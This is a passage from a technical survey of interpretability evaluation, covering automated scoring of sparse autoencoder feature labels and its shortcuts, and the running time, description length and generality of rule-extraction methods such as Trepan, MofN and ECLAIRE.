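Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a model's prediction. If someone first says $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million, the weight of advice is 0.5. It did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden ones. People understood the simpler model better, and in the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely.

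People would have done better to copy the model on ordinary apartments, but they needed to overrule it on unusual ones.

All the participants were members of the public estimating prices, and an engineer looking for faults reads a model differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments after seeing from the weights how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. Visible weights can clearly help a reader who is searching for errors.

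### Scoring feature labels with a second model

Sparse autoencoders can have millions of features, too many to test on people. Researchers therefore often use a language model in place of the reader:

1. They collect texts on which a feature is active.
2. A language model reads some of these texts and writes a short label for the feature.
3. A second model, or the same one in a fresh session, reads the label and predicts when the feature will be active on other texts.
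4. The score is how well these predictions match the feature's real activity.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes three versions of the third step. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is usually a correlation. In detection, it predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a text. In fuzzing, it judges whether the feature is active on highlighted tokens. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) scores yes/no predictions by the share of texts on which they are right.

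Suppose a feature is active on full dates such as "3 March". The test has ten texts, five with a full date and five without. One of the texts without a date contains "every August", and another mentions a Tuesday. Assume that the scoring model understands each of these labels perfectly:

| Label | Active texts right | Inactive texts right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Months of the year" | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.9 |
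| "Days of the week" | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.4 |
| "Day-month collocations in civil-calendar notation" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |

"Days of the week" is clear, but it scores badly because it misdescribes the feature. The third label gets a perfect score, although many people would struggle to understand it. The score therefore mixes comprehensibility with fidelity, because the correct answers come from the feature, not the label. It also measures comprehension by a language model, which may handle wording that a person would not understand.

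To test separately whether a label is clear and whether it is correct, one could give it to several people and compare their predictions with each other and with the feature. For "days of the week", they would agree with each other on all ten texts but with the feature on only four, which would show that the label is clear but wrong.

As with output fidelity, a model that always gives the more common answer can score well without reading the label. Balanced accuracy prevents this by averaging the model's accuracy on active texts with its accuracy on inactive texts, so always predicting "inactive" scores 0.5.

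### Do the scores track human understanding?

A score is evidence about a label only if a model could not get the same score without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that this condition often fails. Chen analyzed fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their labels. The site's software cuts each active example to 17 tokens around the token where the feature responds most strongly, which is therefore nearly always the ninth. As a result, the highlights almost always include the ninth token in active examples but rarely in inactive ones.

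A rule that predicts "yes" whenever the ninth token is highlighted, without using the label or the text, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used both. The stored results do not record the highlights, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the highlights in the inactive examples were actually placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule, which uses only the number of highlights and so does not depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

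These rules show that the test has a shortcut, but not that the language models used it. Chen found no sign that the models followed the ninth-token rule on the few examples where it gives the wrong answer. Whether they used the number of highlights is less clear.

Shuffling the labels among the features is a more direct check. Chen did this on new passages, cut so that the strongest response could fall anywhere in them. Predictions by Jev, a commercial model, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity when the labels were right and 0.013 when they were shuffled. An open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels evidently do help a model predict activity, although a correlation of 0.331 leaves about nine tenths of the variation unexplained. Both models read the same labels, so the gap between 0.331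 and 0.194 comes from the models, and the score therefore depends on the reader, as it does in Muggleton and colleagues' definition.

A high label score also does not guarantee that a feature will respond to new text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines how often a feature responds to newly generated passages meant to activate it. Eight features had label scores above 0.9 but responded to none of these passages, though for three of them the cause may be how the passages began. Features that responded reliably but had label scores of 0.6 or less tended to look interpretable on inspection, so a low score may mean that the language model wrote a poor label for a clear feature.

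For this reason, Paulo and Belrose left out labels. They showed people five short texts, four of which activate a feature, and asked them to pick the odd one out. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 features from a small language model, people were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time on texts that activated the feature most strongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones. This is close agreement, given that people saw only about 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature and that a score of 65% on 15 sets has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

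The human readers were Paulo and Belrose, so the result may not hold for people who don't study such features. Their task also doesn't measure whether a label would help, because it tests only whether a person can see what a feature's examples have in common.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated the plausibility of a system's interpretations of 40 features without seeing the system's own scores. One researcher agreed with the system about whether an interpretation passed in 38 cases, and the other in 37. The sample included low, middle and high scores, so this agreement did not arise simply because nearly everything passed. But plausibility is closer to belief than to understanding, and an expert may find an interpretation plausible without being able to predict anything from it.

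In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators rated the interpretability of 100 features, and most of their ratings differed by less than two points. Average ratings just above 4.4 suggest that the scale stops at 5, which would make this a loose standard of agreement.

None of these three studies tested whether people could use a label to predict when a feature is active. A direct test would give people real and shuffled labels, as Chen did with language models, and check whether the labels with high automated scores are also the ones that improve people's predictions.

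## Scalability in running time and length of description

Craven's definition of scalability separates growth in running time from growth in the length of the description. In his thesis, he also asks how much computation a given level of fidelity requires.

### Searching for rules one unit at a time

Many early methods found conjunctive rules by testing candidates against the network. With n yes/no inputs, a candidate can require each input to be "yes", require it to be "no" or leave it out, so there are 3ⁿ candidates. For a single unit, the number falls to 2ⁿ. A positive weight can only push the unit towards "on" and a negative weight can only push it towards "off", so a rule for turning the unit on needs at most one of the two conditions for each input. For the small network from the first section this is 32 candidates instead of 243, but for a unit with 50 inputs it is still about 10¹⁵.

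The search can also skip candidates by comparing weights. In the small network, if x3 alone doesn't turn the output on, neither x4 nor x5 alone can, because their weights are no larger. Craven reports Sethi and Yoo's result that a search with this shortcut still visits on the order of √(2/(πn)) × 2ⁿ candidates, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for 50 inputs.

A search for all the conjunctive rules cannot do much better than this in the worst case, because the answer can be that long. Suppose a unit has 50 equal weights and turns on when at least 25 inputs are "yes". Every set of 25 inputs gives a separate rule, and no condition can be dropped from any of these rules. There are 1.26 × 10¹⁴ of them.

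Li Min Fu and Stephen Gallant kept their searches manageable by limiting the number of conditions in a rule. With at most three conditions, a unit with 50 inputs has only 20,876 candidates. But with that limit, the search finds no rules for the unit that needs 25 conditions.

The same unit can be written in one line as the m-of-n test 25-of-50. Alexander and Mozer's method finds the best m-of-n test for a unit by comparing on the order of n² templates, a few thousand here. So the exponential running time comes from searching for conjunctive rules, and a method can read the weights without taking exponential time.

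### Trepan's cost for one node

Trepan does not search unit by unit, so the number of units and weights affects it only through the time each query takes. Craven derives a bound on the time it takes to expand one node, and most of that time goes into building the node's test. Let m be the number of examples at the node, n the number of features and v the largest number of values that a feature can have. (These letters have nothing to do with the two numbers in an m-of-n test.)

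1. To score one candidate test, Trepan applies it to all m examples. The test may list every value of every feature, which makes nv conditions, so scoring takes up to mnv operations.
2. At each step of the search, Trepan tries out conditions to add. There are n features, and a numerical feature can have up to m possible thresholds, so it scores up to about mn candidates.
3. Each step adds one condition, so there are at most about nv steps.

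The product is mnv × mn × nv = m²n³v². Generating the examples takes less time. Each artificial example must satisfy the tests on the path to the node, and Craven's bound for generating m examples at depth d is dm²nv + dmn²v². Neither term exceeds m²n³v² as long as d is at most n.

Doubling the number of features multiplies this bound by eight. In a search over 2ⁿ rules, it would square the number of candidates.

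The bound is also very loose. For the promoter problem, with 57 features of four values each and 10,000 examples per node, it comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. But Trepan's tests on this problem averaged nine conditions out of a possible 228, and features with four values need no thresholds. A rough count for tests of that size gives about 10⁹ operations at most. If Trepan is limited to single-feature tests, the bound falls to dm²n, so nearly all of the worst-case running time comes from using m-of-n tests for their compactness.

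Craven's analysis covers one node and leaves out the growth of the tree, which matters more than the exponents. It treats the tree's size as a constant because the user sets the limit. That is fair for the running time of a capped tree, but some networks need enormous trees. For example, if a network outputs "yes" when an odd number of its n inputs are "yes", a tree that tests one feature per node has to check every input on every path. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 internal nodes, or about a million for 20 inputs, so the whole tree is impractical to build even though expanding each node takes little computation.

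The analysis also assumes that each query takes a constant amount of time. Craven checks one exception, the nearest-neighbor classifier, which compares every new case with all the stored training examples. The extra time is about m² per node, too small to change the bound. His largest target models were the ensembles for telephone faults, which averaged 10,839 weights and biases. A model that uses 100 billion weights for every answer needs at least 10¹¹ operations per query, so 10,000 queries would take at least 10¹⁵ operations, more than the bound for the promoter problem.

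A polynomial bound also does not guarantee a practical running time when the inputs are very large. For a text of n = 100 tokens from a vocabulary of v = 50,000, the bound for 10,000 examples is 2.5 × 10²³.

Craven calls his experiments with Trepan an indirect evaluation of scalability, since they show only that the method finished on the networks he tried. He did not time it on networks of increasing size.

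### Rule sets that lengthen with the network

Unit-by-unit methods produce a rule set for every hidden unit, so a larger network has a longer description. Craven objects that the description grows even when the larger network computes a function that is no more complicated.

Network B, from the section on internal computation, has one hidden unit for each of the two m-of-n rules. Suppose someone trains a larger network with ten copies of each hidden unit and the same outputs on all 32 input combinations. A unit-by-unit method writes 20 rules for the hidden units, with 50 feature references, plus an output rule that mentions all 20 units. A query-based method gets the same answers from both networks, so it can return the same two rules, with five feature references, for either one.

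In real networks, hidden units that share a concept each respond a little differently, so their rules also differ slightly. A program could delete exact duplicates, but it cannot simply merge these rules. Someone who wants to know what each hidden unit does may need the full list of rules anyway, but its length is a poor measure of how complicated the network's behavior is.

Trepan avoids this growth because the user limits the size of the tree. If the network's function really is more complicated, the description stays short but its fidelity falls.

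### Extraction from networks with many layers

In deep networks, combining the rules for different layers can scale worse than extracting them. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) describes this problem in two earlier weight-based methods, DeepRED and REM-D. Both start with rules that predict the output from the last hidden layer. They then replace every condition in those rules with rules about the previous layer, repeating this until they reach the inputs.

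Suppose the process starts with one rule that has three conditions, and each replacement expands every condition into three alternative rules of three conditions each. Before any simplification, the first replacement produces 3³ = 27 rules with nine conditions each, and the second produces 27 × 3⁹ = 531,441 rules with 27 conditions each. Running time and length grow this fast because every alternative for one condition has to be combined with every alternative for the others.

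Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own method, ECLAIRE, avoids these combinations:

1. It runs the training examples through the network and records the activations of each hidden layer and the network's answers.
2. For each hidden layer, it uses an ordinary tree learner, C5.0, to find rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations.
3. It takes each rule's conditions as a single unit and records, for every example, whether they all hold.
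4. It uses C5.0 again to find rules that predict this yes/no label directly from the inputs, and gives them the original rule's conclusion.
5. It pools the rules from all the layers and classifies new cases by majority vote among the rules that apply.

If two rules expand into N₁ and N₂ new ones, the result has N₁ + N₂ rules, however many conditions they started with.

With d hidden layers, N examples and at most w activations in a layer, the running time grows as dN³w. The factor N³w arises because C5.0 takes time proportional to N²w to build a tree, and each rule from that tree requires another tree. There are at most N rules because the tree has at most N leaves. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the running time by eight, compared with two for doubling the depth.

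The same reasoning gives a much worse limit on length. Each of the d layers can produce N rules, and each of these can expand into N more, so the pool can hold up to dN² rules, or 300 million for three layers and 10,000 examples. In practice, users can keep the trees small by raising the number of examples that C5.0 requires before it splits a node. Because the rules are pooled, extra layers can also add rules without changing the network's function, which is a milder form of Craven's objection.

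Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on six tasks, including breast cancer prognosis and particle detection, using a 2016 laptop with 16 GB of memory and stopping any run after six hours. They report that ECLAIRE's rule sets were more accurate and more comprehensible than those of two older methods, DeepRED and REM-D, and that it used "orders of magnitude less computational resources". They measured comprehensibility by the number and length of the rules, which leaves out the work of counting votes when several rules apply. The results show a clear improvement over both older methods but provide little evidence about models with billions of weights, because the target models were all ordinary layered networks small enough for the laptop.

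### The cost of a given fidelity

A fast method is of little use if the tree it returns rarely agrees with the network. Craven relates computational effort to fidelity using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of learning from examples that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

A learner receives inputs drawn from a distribution D, together with the outputs of an unknown function f, and returns a hypothesis h. The user chooses a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ. A class of functions is PAC learnable if some algorithm satisfies the following for every f in the class, every D and every ε and δ between 0 and ½:

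P(error(h) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, where error(h) = P(h(x) ≠ f(x)) for x from D.

The algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the number of features, the size of f, 1/ε and 1/δ. The result is only approximately correct because the sample may miss rare inputs, and even that is only probable because the sample may be unrepresentative.

In extraction, f is the target model, so error(h) is one minus the output fidelity. Setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 requires at least 90% fidelity in at least 95% of runs.

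Finding a tree that fits the examples is usually harder than getting enough examples. Suppose a network with 50 yes/no inputs computes the same function as some tree with 16 leaves. There are roughly 2 × 10³⁷ such trees. By a standard bound, any of them meets the target if it perfectly fits (ln(2 × 10³⁷) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which is about 890 in this case. The network can label that many examples very quickly.

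The inputs must come from D. Trepan draws its artificial examples from an estimate of D, so the guarantee would not strictly cover it. Craven points out that a large supply of real but unlabeled cases would solve this, because the network can label them.

A more serious mismatch is the assumption that the network computes a small tree at all. Agnostic PAC learning drops it. The user fixes a set H of allowed descriptions, such as all trees with at most s leaves, and the learner has to come close to the best of them:

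error(h) ≤ (lowest error of any g in H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the small network, with all 32 combinations equally likely, the best single-feature tree with four leaves outputs "yes" if x1, x2 or x3 is "yes". It agrees with the network on 30 combinations, or 93.75%. With ε = 0.05, an agnostic learner limited to four leaves must therefore reach at least 88.75% agreement. Always answering "yes" gives 87.5%, which is slightly too low. A perfect match takes eight leaves, so the learner is not required to find one.

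Craven considers this a better model of extraction, and he seems right, because a person who can read only a small tree wants the best small tree. It requires more examples, but the number is still manageable. For 16 leaves, 50 inputs and the same ε and δ, the standard bound is about 18,000 examples.

When Craven wrote, one agnostic algorithm for trees was available. This algorithm, T2, finds the best tree with two levels of tests. Extending it to d levels takes time on the order of nᵈmᵈ⁻¹ log m. With 50 features and 10,000 examples, this is about 3 × 10⁸ for two levels and 4 × 10²⁵ for five. T2 was more accurate than C4.5 on only five of 15 problems, and two levels were too few for several of the others. Craven left open under what assumptions Trepan, or a modified version of it, would learn efficiently.

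### Later results on learning trees with queries

Research since then has concentrated on proper learning, in which the algorithm must return a tree of the required size, not just any program that predicts well. This restriction matters for extraction because the output has to be readable. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) lists several efficient algorithms that use queries, but some of them return a polynomial in the input features, which is little easier to read than a network.

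Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, gave a proper and agnostic algorithm for yes/no features. It queries f and returns a tree with at most s leaves, whose error is within ε of the best possible for that size. The guarantee holds with high probability when all input combinations are equally likely.

Their algorithm chooses tests by influence. A feature's influence is the probability that replacing its value with a coin toss changes the output of f. In the small network, x1 and x2 each have an influence of 0.125, and x3, x4 and x5 each have 0.0625. A simple greedy learner would put the most influential feature at the root and repeat this on each branch. For some functions with small trees, the greedy tree needs about s^(log s) leaves before it does noticeably better than guessing.

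Blanc and colleagues instead try several of the most influential features at every node. They prove that a small tree can be pruned, with little loss of agreement, until every remaining test has a noticeable influence at its own node. The influences in a tree with s leaves add up to at most log s, so only a few features can be that influential at once, and the algorithm can safely ignore the rest.

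When the tree size s is polynomial in n, the running time is about n^(log log n), compared with n^(log n) for the best earlier algorithms. This grows much more slowly but is still impractical. The full bound is roughly n² × (s/ε)^(log((log s)/ε)), with an unknown constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the factor after n² is already about 10¹⁴ for 32 leaves and ε = 0.1.

A year later, it was still unknown whether a truly polynomial algorithm exists for equally likely inputs, and *Open Problem* (2022) posed the question. It also explains that queries matter because a broad family of algorithms that learn only from statistics of random examples provably needs about n^(log s) steps. Outside extraction, queries are often unrealistic, because someone would have to supply the correct answer for every strange input the algorithm makes up. In extraction, the algorithm can get each answer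 by running the network on that input.

Real inputs are not equally likely, however. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) allow arbitrary distributions and consider a function that some tree with s leaves computes exactly. They prove that for some fixed ε above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tree with s leaves and error at most ε, unless Boolean satisfiability has a fast randomized algorithm, which few computer scientists expect. The fastest known method takes time exponential in n.

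The proof turns a problem about graphs into one about decision trees. A vertex cover is a set of points in a graph that touches every edge, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. For a given graph, Koch and colleagues define a function with one yes/no input per point. It outputs "yes" when exactly two inputs are "yes" and an edge joins those two points. A good tree tests the points of a small vertex cover first, because if all of them are "no", no edge can join two "yes" points and the tree can stop. For example, if ten points are each joined only to a central one, the tree can test the center first and output "no" if the center is "no". A small tree therefore corresponds to a small cover, so a program that always found the smallest tree would also solve the graph problem. The full proof enlarges this function to make the difference in tree size big enough to matter, and identifies a small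 set of inputs on which any small tree must fail if the graph has no small cover.

| Result | Inputs | Running time | Leaves in the tree returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrenfeucht and Haussler (1989) | any distribution | about n^(log s) | up to about n^(log s) |
| Blanc and colleagues | all combinations equally likely | about n² × s^(log log s), for a fixed ε | at most s |
| Koch and colleagues | any distribution | not polynomial, under the usual assumptions | at most s |

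The exponents in the table leave out constants. In the first row, the learner may return a much larger tree than necessary, with up to about 3 × 10⁸ leaves for 50 features and s = 32.

### What the proofs imply for extraction

The hardness result covers weight-based methods as well as query-based ones. Koch and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even if the algorithm receives complete descriptions of the distribution and of the function, which may even be given as a larger decision tree. A neural network can compute anything that a decision tree of similar size can, so in the worst case, reading the weights does not help to find the smallest tree.

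*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that the problem remains hard even when the tree only has to be within a constant factor of the smallest possible size.

These are worst-case results, and nobody has shown that networks trained on medical records or exchange rates resemble the functions in the proofs. The proof also fixes a particular ε, which may be small, so it does not rule out a fast method that always finds a small tree with, say, 80% fidelity whenever a perfect tree of that size exists.

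A low fidelity score can mean that the network has no better short description or that the extraction method failed to find one. When Trepan's tree for the exchange-rate network stuck at about 80% fidelity, either explanation was possible. A thousand queries on real cases are enough to measure a tree's fidelity, but it is hard in general to establish that no other tree of the same size would score higher.

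These proofs do not settle Craven's question about Trepan, because they concern trees that test one feature at a time and Trepan uses m-of-n tests. Trepan does share the greedy approach, however. Kearns and Mansour showed in 1996 that greedy learners much like C4.5 can reach any accuracy if, under every distribution, some available test does slightly better than guessing. That condition can fail for very simple functions. Suppose a network with five inputs outputs "yes" when exactly one of x1 and x2 is "yes". A tree with four leaves describes it perfectly, but the information gain of every single feature is zero, so information gain gives no basis for testing x1 before x5. Influence does distinguish them, since it is 0.5 for x1 and x2 and zero for the other three. Trepan can already query the network, so it could in principle use influence to choose where to start.

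### Costs and lengths on language models

Sparse autoencoders move much of the computation needed for extraction into training a second network. For each feature, this network stores one vector that detects the feature in the model's activations and another that writes it back. An autoencoder with F features, trained on activations of w numbers each, therefore has about 2wF weights. With 4,096 numbers and a million features, it has 8.2 billion weights, as many as a medium-sized language model, and it covers only one point in the target model. If the autoencoder computes every feature for every token, the computation needed to train it is proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Collecting the activations also requires running the target model.

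The formula gives the computation needed for a chosen number of features, but not how many features a given level of fidelity requires, which is the more important unknown. Even with 10 million features, the replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer model matched it only half the time on harder prompts.

A description of that length is impractical to read in full, since a million labels at five seconds each would take about 1,400 hours. A reader needs far fewer labels to explain one output, since the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. It helps to report both the length of the whole description and the length of the part that applies to one case, because they can differ by several orders of magnitude.

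Labels are also informal. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to replace them with explicit rules, which make the length of a description easier to count. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. The basic form is a skip-gram rule, in which the feature is active if one item appears earlier in the text and another appears at the current position. For one feature in the first layer, a single rule with "If" earlier in the text and "then" at the current position accounts for most of the behavior.

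The number of possible pairs is the square of the number of input features, so 25,000 input features would give 625 million pairs for every output feature. Friedman and colleagues reduce this number in two stages. They keep the 100 earlier items that, judging by the head's weights, promote the output feature most strongly. For each of these, they keep the 100 current items that attend to it most strongly. This leaves 10,000 pairs, which they rank either by weights alone or by how much each pair affects the feature on a small set of training texts. The second ranking finds more of the feature's active cases with fewer rules but produces more false alarms.

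About 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. In higher layers, the rules fit less closely and each feature needs more of them, partly because skip-gram rules leave out suppression, where a third item earlier in the text prevents the feature from responding. Suppression occurs even in the first layer, in over a quarter of the features according to the paper's abstract. A few features depend on whether one item appears more often than another, which no list of simple pairs can express.

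A hundred rules may be a reasonable length for one feature, but the study sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. At 100 rules each, describing this sample alone would take 1.44 million rules. The model is also tiny by current standards, and an experiment on one model cannot show how the number of rules per feature changes with model size.

The rules probably fit ordinary text less well than the study's test passages, which were the 100 that activate each feature most strongly and 100 that do not activate it at all. This sample leaves out weak activations and makes active cases far more common than normal. Suppose the rules correctly identify 90% of active cases and wrongly flag 5% of inactive ones. In a balanced test, 95% of their "active" predictions are right, but if the feature is active on only one token in a thousand, fewer than 2% are. Reducing the false positives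 would presumably require longer rules or more exceptions.

In the first layer, the items in a rule are words or parts of words, so a person can read the rule directly. In later layers, the items are features that themselves need descriptions. Friedman and colleagues suggest substituting the rules of one layer into those of the next, at least for models without MLPs, but acknowledge that the list of rules keeps growing. The same growth occurs in DeepRED. If each feature has 100 rules and each rule refers to two features of the layer below, a second-layer feature expands into 100 × 100 × 100 = one million rules about words, and a third-layer feature into 10¹⁴.

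## Generality across kinds of model

An extraction method's generality depends on what it requires of its target model. If every model that meets method A's requirements also meets method B's, then B is at least as general as A.

Generality differs from generalization and portability. "Generalization" usually means how well a trained model predicts new cases, which Craven calls predictive accuracy. Portability, in the 1995 scheme of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, is much closer to generality, but they designed the scheme for neural networks, whereas Craven also wants methods to work on ensembles and nearest-neighbor classifiers. People also call software portable if it runs elsewhere after modest changes. Craven's criterion is stricter, and several recent methods worked on new architectures only after someone had modified them.

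### What methods demand

Some methods need a special training procedure. In Craven's account, Blasig's method adds a term to the training objective that pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every threshold towards an odd multiple of 3. A unit with three weights of 6 and a threshold of 9 is then a 2-of-3 test. Other methods need a particular architecture. Tresp and Hollatz use networks in which each hidden unit responds to one region of the input space, so each unit translates into a conjunctive rule without any search.

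The table lists the demands from the hardest to the easiest for someone who already has a trained model.

| Demand | Can the owner of a trained model meet it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Special training procedure | Only by training another model | Blasig |
| Particular architecture | Only by building another model, unless it already fits | Tresp and Hollatz |
| Particular activation function | Only if the model already uses it, or something close | Fu |
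| Discrete inputs | Sometimes, by dividing numbers into ranges | Alexander and Mozer |
| Weights or internal activations | Yes, with access to the model's files | ECLAIRE |
| Answers to chosen inputs | Yes, if the model can be run | Trepan |

Most methods have several requirements, so they can't all be ranked from least to most general. Alexander and Mozer's method, for example, requires both discrete inputs and sigmoid units (whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1). Fu's method also requires sigmoid units, so neither it nor Tresp and Hollatz's method is more general than the other.

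Some methods require the trained network to behave in ways that cannot be checked from its design. Unit-by-unit methods, for example, assume that every unit is nearly on or nearly off. Craven points out that this often fails even for output units when there are more than two classes, because the predicted class is the one whose unit is most active. If three output units have activations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the network predicts the first class, but a unit-by-unit method would treat all three as off.

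A method may also apply to more kinds of model than its classification suggests. Craven lists Saito and Nakano's method among those that need sigmoid units, but he describes it as testing each candidate rule by setting the inputs and checking which class the network predicts. That test would work on any classifier with yes/no inputs, although it sometimes accepts rules that are too broad.

### MofN and its need for clustered weights

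MofN shows how a method's requirements can come from its original purpose. Towell and Shavlik designed it for networks that start out as expert rules (*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, 1993). A program called KBANN turns each rule's conclusion into a unit and gives its conditions weights of about 4, or −4 for a condition that must be false. All other weights start near zero. Training on examples then corrects the network, and MofN turns it back into rules.

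Towell and Shavlik also assume that training doesn't change what each unit means, so an extracted rule can keep the name of the expert rule it came from. Rules extracted from an ordinary network can't be named this way because its hidden units have no names.

Suppose training produces a unit with a threshold of 4.5 and weights of 7.2, 7.0, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 and 0.3 on six yes/no inputs. MofN works as follows:

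1. It merges the closest groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves {7.2, 7.0}, {2.6, 2.5, 2.4} and {0.3}.
2. It replaces each weight with its group's average: 7.1, 2.5 or 0.3.
3. It removes groups that cannot affect the result. The weight of 0.3 can raise a total of 2.5 only to 2.8, still below 4.5, so it goes. MofN also removes any group that makes no difference on the training examples.
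4. It retrains the thresholds with the weights held fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when units turn on. Suppose the threshold here stays at 4.5.
5. It writes the unit as a weighted rule: "yes" if 7.1 times the number of "yes" inputs among x1 and x2, plus 2.5 times the number among x3, x4 and x5, exceeds 4.5.
6. It simplifies this to 1-of-{x1, x2} or 2-of-{x3, x4, x5}, the rules for the small network from the first section.

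Grouping saves work because only the number of "yes" inputs in each group matters. The two remaining groups have 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs of counts, compared with 32 combinations of individual inputs. For 50 inputs in two groups of 25, there are 676 pairs of counts instead of about 10¹⁵ combinations. But if the five weights were 7.1, 5.6, 4.1, 2.6 and 1.1, each would form its own group and MofN would save nothing.

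Ordinary training gives weights no particular reason to form groups, and Towell reported in 1991 that MofN did not find small, accurate rule sets for ordinary networks. Craven and Shavlik therefore changed the training. They used soft weight-sharing, which Nowlan and Hinton had developed to improve predictive accuracy. It minimizes

λ × (training error) − Σᵢ log(Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ)).

Here pⱼ(wᵢ) is the height of the j-th bell curve at weight wᵢ, πⱼ is that curve's share of the mixture, and λ sets the importance of the training error. A weight near the middle of a tall, narrow curve incurs only a small penalty, so training pulls the weights into groups. Training also adjusts the curves' positions, widths and shares. Craven gave each unit its own five curves because MofN groups each unit's weights separately.

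Rules extracted from networks trained this way agreed with the networks on 91.5% of test cases for stress in English words and 89.3% for promoters. Trepan does not need the special training, and its trees agreed with the same networks on 92.1% and 91.7% of cases.

Craven then ran MofN on networks trained without soft weight-sharing. For promoters, the rules were about as accurate and as long as before, which surprised him. For word stress, accuracy was almost the same (83.1% against 83.0%), but the rules had an average of 724.5 conditions instead of 616.1. Another table in the thesis gives 661.9 instead of 616.1 for what appear to be the same rule sets, which would reduce the difference from 108 conditions to 63. So on these two problems, MofN did not need clustered weights to maintain its accuracy, though the rules could be longer without them. Retraining the thresholds may correct much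 of the error that averaging dissimilar weights introduces.

### Does special training avoid the problem?

Craven argues that methods that depend on special training or a special architecture have "dodged the issue", an objection that covers his own extension of MofN. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the training data. People choose a standard network because its bias suits their problem. A network with a different design or training procedure will probably have a different bias, so explaining it does not explain the original network.

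The best reply is that people can use the special network instead of the standard one. If it predicts equally well, they lose nothing by switching, and the description then applies to the model they use. Soft weight-sharing, for example, was originally designed to improve predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a modern version of this approach as "interpretability by design". One of its examples is the weight-sparse transformer, a language model in which most weights are zero.

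This reply works for anyone free to choose the model, but not for someone who has to vet a network that a hospital already uses. A different network may be just as accurate and still disagree with the hospital's on many cases. The survey notes that deployed systems still use conventional dense architectures, so there is still demand for methods that explain existing models.

### Trepan's two assumptions

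Craven says Trepan assumes only that each input is a list of feature values and that the model's outputs are categories. He relaxes the second assumption by allowing outputs that someone can sort into categories, as he did with predicted rises and falls in the exchange rate. Trepan can also describe a model in one context, by holding some features fixed, or describe when a group of hidden units is highly active. The last use requires access to the units' activations, not just the model's outputs.

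Both assumptions are easy to satisfy formally, but images, text and long answers satisfy them in ways that may not help a reader.

Trepan could run on an image classifier, since a color image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. But a test such as "the red value of pixel 30,412 is above 0.6" means almost nothing to a reader, and shifting the image by one pixel can change most of the features without changing what the image shows. Trepan also has to generate artificial examples, and its generator missed dependencies among the features of telephone faults. Neighboring pixels in an image depend strongly on each other, so many of the artificial images would probably look like noise, and the tree would partly describe how the classifier responds to noise.

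Features such as "has whiskers" would be easier to read, but the classifier can't take them as input. Someone would first have to turn each list of features into a picture, and the classifier might give different answers for different pictures that fit the same list. So a useful feature has to be both readable and usable as input. Craven's medical features, such as cholesterol and sex, happened to be both.

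Text raises a similar problem. If the features are the words at each position, adding one word at the start shifts all the others. If the features record only which words occur, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have identical features, so any tree built on them gives both sentences the same output. If the model gives different outputs for the two, the tree will disagree with it on at least one. If both sentences are equally common, the tree's fidelity on them cannot exceed 50%, however large the tree is.

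A model that writes long answers has too many possible outputs to treat each one as a category. An answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms, so someone must group the answers into categories, such as whether the model refused the request. Trepan could then describe when the model refuses, but not what it writes otherwise. The same prompt may also get different answers on different runs. If the model refuses a certain prompt 70% of the time, a description that gives one fixed answer for that prompt can match at most 70% of the runs. One could label each prompt with the most common of several answers, but this multiplies the number of queries.

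### Running a method and learning from it

A method that needs only query access works on many kinds of model, but its results may be useless even as descriptions of a model's outputs. For example, Trepan can query the previous section's network, which checks for an odd number of "yes" inputs, but no small tree of single-feature tests describes that network. A report that Trepan ran successfully on a model therefore needs to include a fidelity figure and a readable tree.

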